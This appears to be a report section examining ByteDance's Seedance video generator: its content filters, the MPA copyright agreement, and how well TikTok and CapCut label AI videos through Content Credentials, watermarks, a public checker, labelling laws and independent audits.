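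ByteDance can also change its safety settings. Reallusion, an animation software company, says in its *Seedance 2.0 Policy & Guidelines for Wan 2.2 Animate and Seedance 2.0* that it contacted ByteDance about these settings, and that the filter for sexual and other adult content is now more moderate. Celebrities, public figures and copyrighted characters are still blocked. Private people are not on that list, so their protection depends on whatever checks apply to uploaded faces.

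### The agreement with the Motion Picture Association

On 17 August 2026 ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association announced a memorandum of understanding that sets out a shared framework for guardrails on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. Its stated goal is to protect intellectual property. The agreement covers the models as offered by TikTok, the American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, among others, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026).

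The MPA and ByteDance did not publish the specific terms of their agreement, as TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026) noted. Outsiders can't check whether ByteDance is keeping to them. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* noted that the agreement deals more with what the models produce than with the films ByteDance may have used to train them. The agreement is not a licence, and the studios do not appear to be getting paid.

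Both sides presented it as progress. In February the association's chairman, Charles Rivkin, had said Seedance operated "without meaningful safeguards", but in August he credited ByteDance with "meaningful guardrails". ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, said responsible AI innovation went together with protecting rightsholders. The association also says ByteDance acted on its feedback, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026).

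Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* describes the agreement as protecting the trade group's members, seven studio groups including Disney, Netflix and Universal. Actors may benefit indirectly, since a filter that blocks Walter White, for example, should also block many fake videos of Bryan Cranston. But the agreement, as publicly described, does not cover actors outside protected roles or private people.

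### Traced and feared misuse

The best-documented cases are from February 2026, because the people who made the videos said which model they had used. Pan tested Seedance 2.0 on himself and showed that it could imitate a real voice without a recording. The Cruise–Pitt fight video used two celebrities' likenesses, apparently without permission. The Motion Picture Association also relied on videos publicly attributed to Seedance in its letter, although its complaint was about copied characters.

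Coverage of the controversy mentions scams and political fakes only as fears. TechNode warned that criminals could use the voice feature for fraud, deepfake news or attacks on someone's reputation, but did not report a victim. The OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classified the March release as a hazard and said no harm had been reported. This is weak reassurance because the entry covers only news about the release, not what users did afterwards.

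Sexual deepfakes are especially hard to count because victims may not want publicity and makers have good reason to hide which tool they used. CapCut says its invisible watermark will help it recognise Seedance videos even after someone has altered them, so ByteDance may be able to trace cases that outsiders can't.

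## TikTok's labelling commitments and the videos they reach

The watermark that CapCut puts in Seedance videos is invisible, so viewers on TikTok depend on the "AI-generated" label in the video player. Either the person posting the video or TikTok adds this label. TikTok can add it only after recognising that AI made the video. Content Credentials and invisible watermarks can help TikTok recognise such videos.

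### How each mark works and how it gets lost

An AI label on TikTok is part of the post, not the video file. Everyone who sees the post can read the label, but it is lost when someone saves the video and reposts it elsewhere.

Content Credentials are a record, stored inside a video file, of how the video was made. The tool that makes the video adds the record and signs it with a secret key. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the video, so anyone with compatible software can check who issued the record and whether the video has changed since. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that the credentials in a clip from OpenAI's video app Sora included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

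The signature on this metadata only exposes forgery and alteration. Anyone can still delete the whole record, although the newspaper called it tamperproof, and the file then looks like one that never had credentials. People can also remove the metadata by accident. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it to a different platform was enough to remove it, as was cropping the video.

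An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes spread through the picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is in the video itself, it can survive the loss of metadata and some editing. Heavier changes can destroy it, especially if another AI model redraws the frames. The main drawback is that outsiders usually can't read the watermark without a detector from the company that created it.

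### What TikTok has promised

TikTok's broadest rule requires creators to label AI content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people, according to TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*. The rule dates from the first half of 2023 or earlier and exempts cartoon-style AI content, as Fortune (2024) reported. It applies whichever company's model made the video, so it covers every realistic Seedance clip on TikTok, but compliance depends entirely on the creator's honesty.

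In September 2023, TikTok introduced a button for creators to label AI-generated content (*New labels for disclosing AI-generated content*, 2023). Creators could use a sticker or caption instead, according to Engadget's *TikTok now lets creators label AI-generated content*. TikTok (2024) prohibits harmfully misleading AI content whether or not it is labelled.

In 2023 TikTok also committed to a framework of voluntary recommendations on synthetic media from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. In May 2024 it promised to label AI content that people upload from outside TikTok, as Fortune (2024) reported. It does this by reading Content Credentials at upload, and it also adds them to AI content made with its own tools.

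TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* announced an invisible watermark on 24 November 2025. TikTok said it would start adding the watermark within weeks to videos made with its own AI tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to videos uploaded with Content Credentials. The commitment therefore covers a video made elsewhere only if its credentials are intact when it reaches TikTok.

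On 10 July 2026 TikTok announced that it was joining the Steering Committee of C2PA, the industry group behind Content Credentials, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). It had been an ordinary member. C2PA (2026) said TikTok would help guide the standard's technical development, but mentioned no target for how much AI content TikTok should label.

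All of these commitments name TikTok and none binds ByteDance, so they don't require ByteDance to mark videos that other companies generate through Volcano Engine or BytePlus. The announcements also don't make clear whether the American joint venture, which now controls moderation for US users, must keep the promises TikTok made before the transfer or those TikTok's global business has made since.

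### CapCut's promises and TikTok's checker

CapCut says it puts visible watermarks and Content Credentials on AI-generated content, in addition to the invisible watermark on Seedance videos. It says it will use the invisible watermark to "take action" against videos when needed, but it doesn't promise that TikTok will label them.

TikTok can probably read CapCut's watermark. On 19 November 2026, TikTok launched a public checker in its Transparency Center, where anyone can upload a file without an account. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the checker covers CapCut, Dreamina, Pippit and Hypic, another ByteDance app, by looking for invisible watermarks and metadata. TikTok had described its own watermark in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* as one that "only we can read", and it still runs the detector that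 the public can now use.

Other accounts leave some doubt about how the checker handles CapCut videos. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes TikTok's own wording, which mentions only "TikTok's AI creation features". *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* (Elia, 2026) identifies the two signals as Content Credentials and VeraDura, TikTok's watermark. The checker might therefore recognise a CapCut file only by its credentials, unless CapCut also uses VeraDura or TikTok can detect CapCut's separate watermark. Removing the metadata from a CapCut export and running it through the checker could settle this, but no such test appears to have been published.

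There is also no public confirmation that TikTok checks videos for CapCut's watermark when people post them. Unlike an automatic label, which everyone sees, a checker helps a suspicious viewer who downloads a clip and uploads it for checking. Elia also warns that a file without marks may still be AI-made, because it could come from another company's tool or have lost its marks.

TikTok announced a wider release of Likeness Detection at the same time. The tool lets eligible creators and public figures verify their identity, receive alerts about AI videos that may show them, and report those videos to TikTok, but other people don't get the alerts.

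### Labelling laws

Since 1 September 2025, China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have required services that generate realistic video to add a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check for the metadata and show viewers a notice, including when they find other signs that AI made a video.

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on companies that supply or use AI tools. Article 50(2) requires suppliers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect. Article 50(4) requires a business that publishes a deepfake to disclose it. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, every supplier's output had to be detectable in some way by 2 December.

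The deepfake rule is narrower than TikTok's rule for creators. It doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It also applies only to content that resembles something real, so a completely invented presenter may fall outside it. TikTok's rule would still require a label if that presenter looked realistic.

Kuipers (2025) points out in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, that neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act directly requires platforms to label AI content. TikTok has legal duties for the AI tools it supplies in Europe, but when it labels videos made with other tools, it is mostly following its own voluntary commitments.

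The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. It has one section for suppliers of AI tools and another for organisations that publish the results. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part that includes a commitment to build a public detector. The Commission names only ten companies as examples of signatories to the suppliers' section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Synthesia. TikTok and ByteDance aren't among them, but either could still have signed. The AI Act applies to both whether or not they sign. Signing mainly makes enforcement more predictable, because regulators will focus on whether a company follows the code.

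California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. It requires suppliers of AI tools with at least a million users to offer a free public detector for their own output. TikTok launched its checker more than three months later. Another California law will require large platforms to show users any information in a file that indicates AI generation. The law as signed applies this duty to platforms from 1 January 2027, though The Washington Post had expected it to begin in 2026.

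### One clip, five routes

Suppose someone uses Seedance to make a realistic video of a person talking to the camera. The marks in the file, and the duty to disclose that AI made it, vary with the route:

| Route | Marks in the file | Who can read them | Who should disclose or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symphony ad on TikTok | Probably Content Credentials and TikTok's watermark | Anyone with C2PA software; TikTok | The advertiser, under TikTok's ad policy |
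| CapCut export posted to TikTok, metadata intact | Visible mark, Content Credentials, CapCut's invisible watermark | Viewers; anyone with C2PA software; CapCut and probably TikTok | The creator; TikTok has promised to read the credentials |
| Same file, metadata lost | Visible mark unless cropped out; invisible watermark | Viewers; CapCut and probably TikTok | The creator |
| Another company's Seedance service, posted to TikTok | Depends on the service | Depends on the marks | The creator; TikTok if it can read credentials |
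| Jimeng clip posted to Douyin | Visible notice and metadata mark, under Chinese law | Viewers; Douyin | The user and Douyin |

The Symphony ad should be the easiest to label. TikTok supplies the tool and sells the advertising space, so it could record that AI made the ad without detecting anything. Its watermark announcement covers "TikTok tools" but doesn't name Symphony, so the marks in the table are only probable. If the ad shows a real person, the advertiser also has a duty under the EU's deepfake rule.

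TikTok is most likely to recognise a video made elsewhere if it is a CapCut export with intact metadata. TikTok should read the credentials, label the video, and add its own watermark in case the credentials are later lost. This works only if TikTok's software can interpret those particular credentials. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA standard and that Pinterest recognised only OpenAI's. TikTok and CapCut have had years to make their systems compatible, but some exports may still go unlabelled.

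When the same file loses its metadata, TikTok can no longer recognise it by its documented method. Viewers may still see the visible mark. CapCut may still be able to trace the video through its invisible watermark, and TikTok's checker might recognise it too. But the only clear duty to label the post now falls on the creator, who may be trying to deceive viewers. TikTok also uses software that looks for signs of AI without relying on marks, although its accuracy on Seedance clips is unknown.

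It is harder to predict whether TikTok will label a clip made through another company's service. The Business of Fashion explains that automatic labelling works only if both the AI tool's maker and the platform use the standard. CapCut's promises don't cover other companies' services. Its notice says the watermark identifies content made with "this model", which could mean that ByteDance builds it into Seedance everywhere, but the notice is about CapCut. Markings can differ between versions of the same model. According to The Washington Post, OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the Content Credentials that its public app used. In the EU, someone in the supply chain must still make the output detectable, but TikTok may not have the right detector.

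TikTok's labelling commitments don't cover a Jimeng clip posted to Douyin. Chinese law requires Jimeng to mark the file, Douyin to check it and the user to declare it as AI-generated. Douyin therefore has a stronger legal duty than TikTok has for a similar upload in Europe. If the user posts the clip to TikTok instead, TikTok's creator rule applies. The reported list of apps that the public checker covers includes Dreamina but not Jimeng, so TikTok may not recognise the file.

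### Tests of the labels

For an audit in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but no other AI video in the audit, though it had promised more than a year earlier to label AI content uploaded from elsewhere. TikTok did not dispute the findings.

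The Washington Post confirmed that a Sora clip had Content Credentials, then posted it on eight platforms in the same month, using the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to find out. All eight platforms, including TikTok, removed the credentials from the posted video. One clip isn't enough to reliably estimate how often each platform discloses AI videos, but this one had the metadata that TikTok had said it would read.

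TikTok did better in a March 2026 test. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. TikTok labelled about a third. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while YouTube labelled roughly half and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results also depended on the device used for the upload.

TikTok missed some AI images in March because Meta had marked them with a different type of metadata, which TikTok did not pick up, according to IPTC. CapCut uses Content Credentials, so TikTok might detect its exports more reliably than Meta's images.

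Neither audit appears to have included a CapCut or Dreamina export. The October audit came closest to testing a ByteDance generator, because it used TikTok's in-app tool, but TikTok hasn't disclosed which model each of its tools uses. The Washington Post used only OpenAI's Sora. The results are good evidence that TikTok failed to label many AI uploads, but they don't show how often it labels Seedance videos.

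In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested detectors instead of labels. They examined thirteen companies, including TikTok, and ran 243 tests. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. TikTok was probably one of them, since it didn't announce its checker until November. Of the other six, only one company's detector correctly identified every image from its own AI tool.

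For a June 2025 thesis, Kuipers collected more than 12,000 ordinary TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos through AI-related hashtags. Creators had added most of the labels on TikTok, and the platform appeared to have added very few. Many TikTok videos that needed a label under the company's rules didn't have one. The thesis predates TikTok's watermark, and the sample probably overrepresents creators who are open about using AI, because they chose the hashtags used to find the videos.

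It can be hard for outsiders to check whether advertisers label AI content. In March 2026 a reporter for The Verge wrote that they had not seen the AI disclosure required by TikTok's advertising policy for several weeks, though they suspected that AI had made some of the ads they saw. Samsung had left the label off several AI videos on its TikTok accounts. The report is evidence that advertisers ignored the policy, but it doesn't show that Symphony failed to mark its output, because it doesn't establish that any of these videos came from Symphony or used a ByteDance model.

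### TikTok's count of labelled videos

TikTok said in November 2025 that its methods had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. The figure was over 3 billion by July 2026, through a combination of Content Credentials, creators' labels and invisible watermarks, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*. Elia reports a total of more than 5 billion in November 2026.

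These numbers show that TikTok labels AI videos on a huge scale, but not what share of AI videos get a label. Calculating that share would require the total number of AI videos on TikTok, which the company hasn't published. Five billion correct labels would cover 83% of 6 billion AI videos, but only 10% of 50 billion. The number of labels could also grow quickly while the share fell, if people were posting AI videos even faster than TikTok and its creators were labelling them.

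The total also includes both creators' labels and TikTok's own, so it can't show how well automatic labelling works. It may include mistaken labels on real footage.

TikTok says it removed over 99% of rule-breaking AI content before any user reported it, according to IT之家's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), a Chinese report on the November announcement. That figure covers only violations that TikTok's systems or users found, so a deepfake that both missed wouldn't lower it. To measure the labelling rate, TikTok or an outside auditor would need to take a random sample of posts, establish which ones AI had made, and count how many of those had a label.
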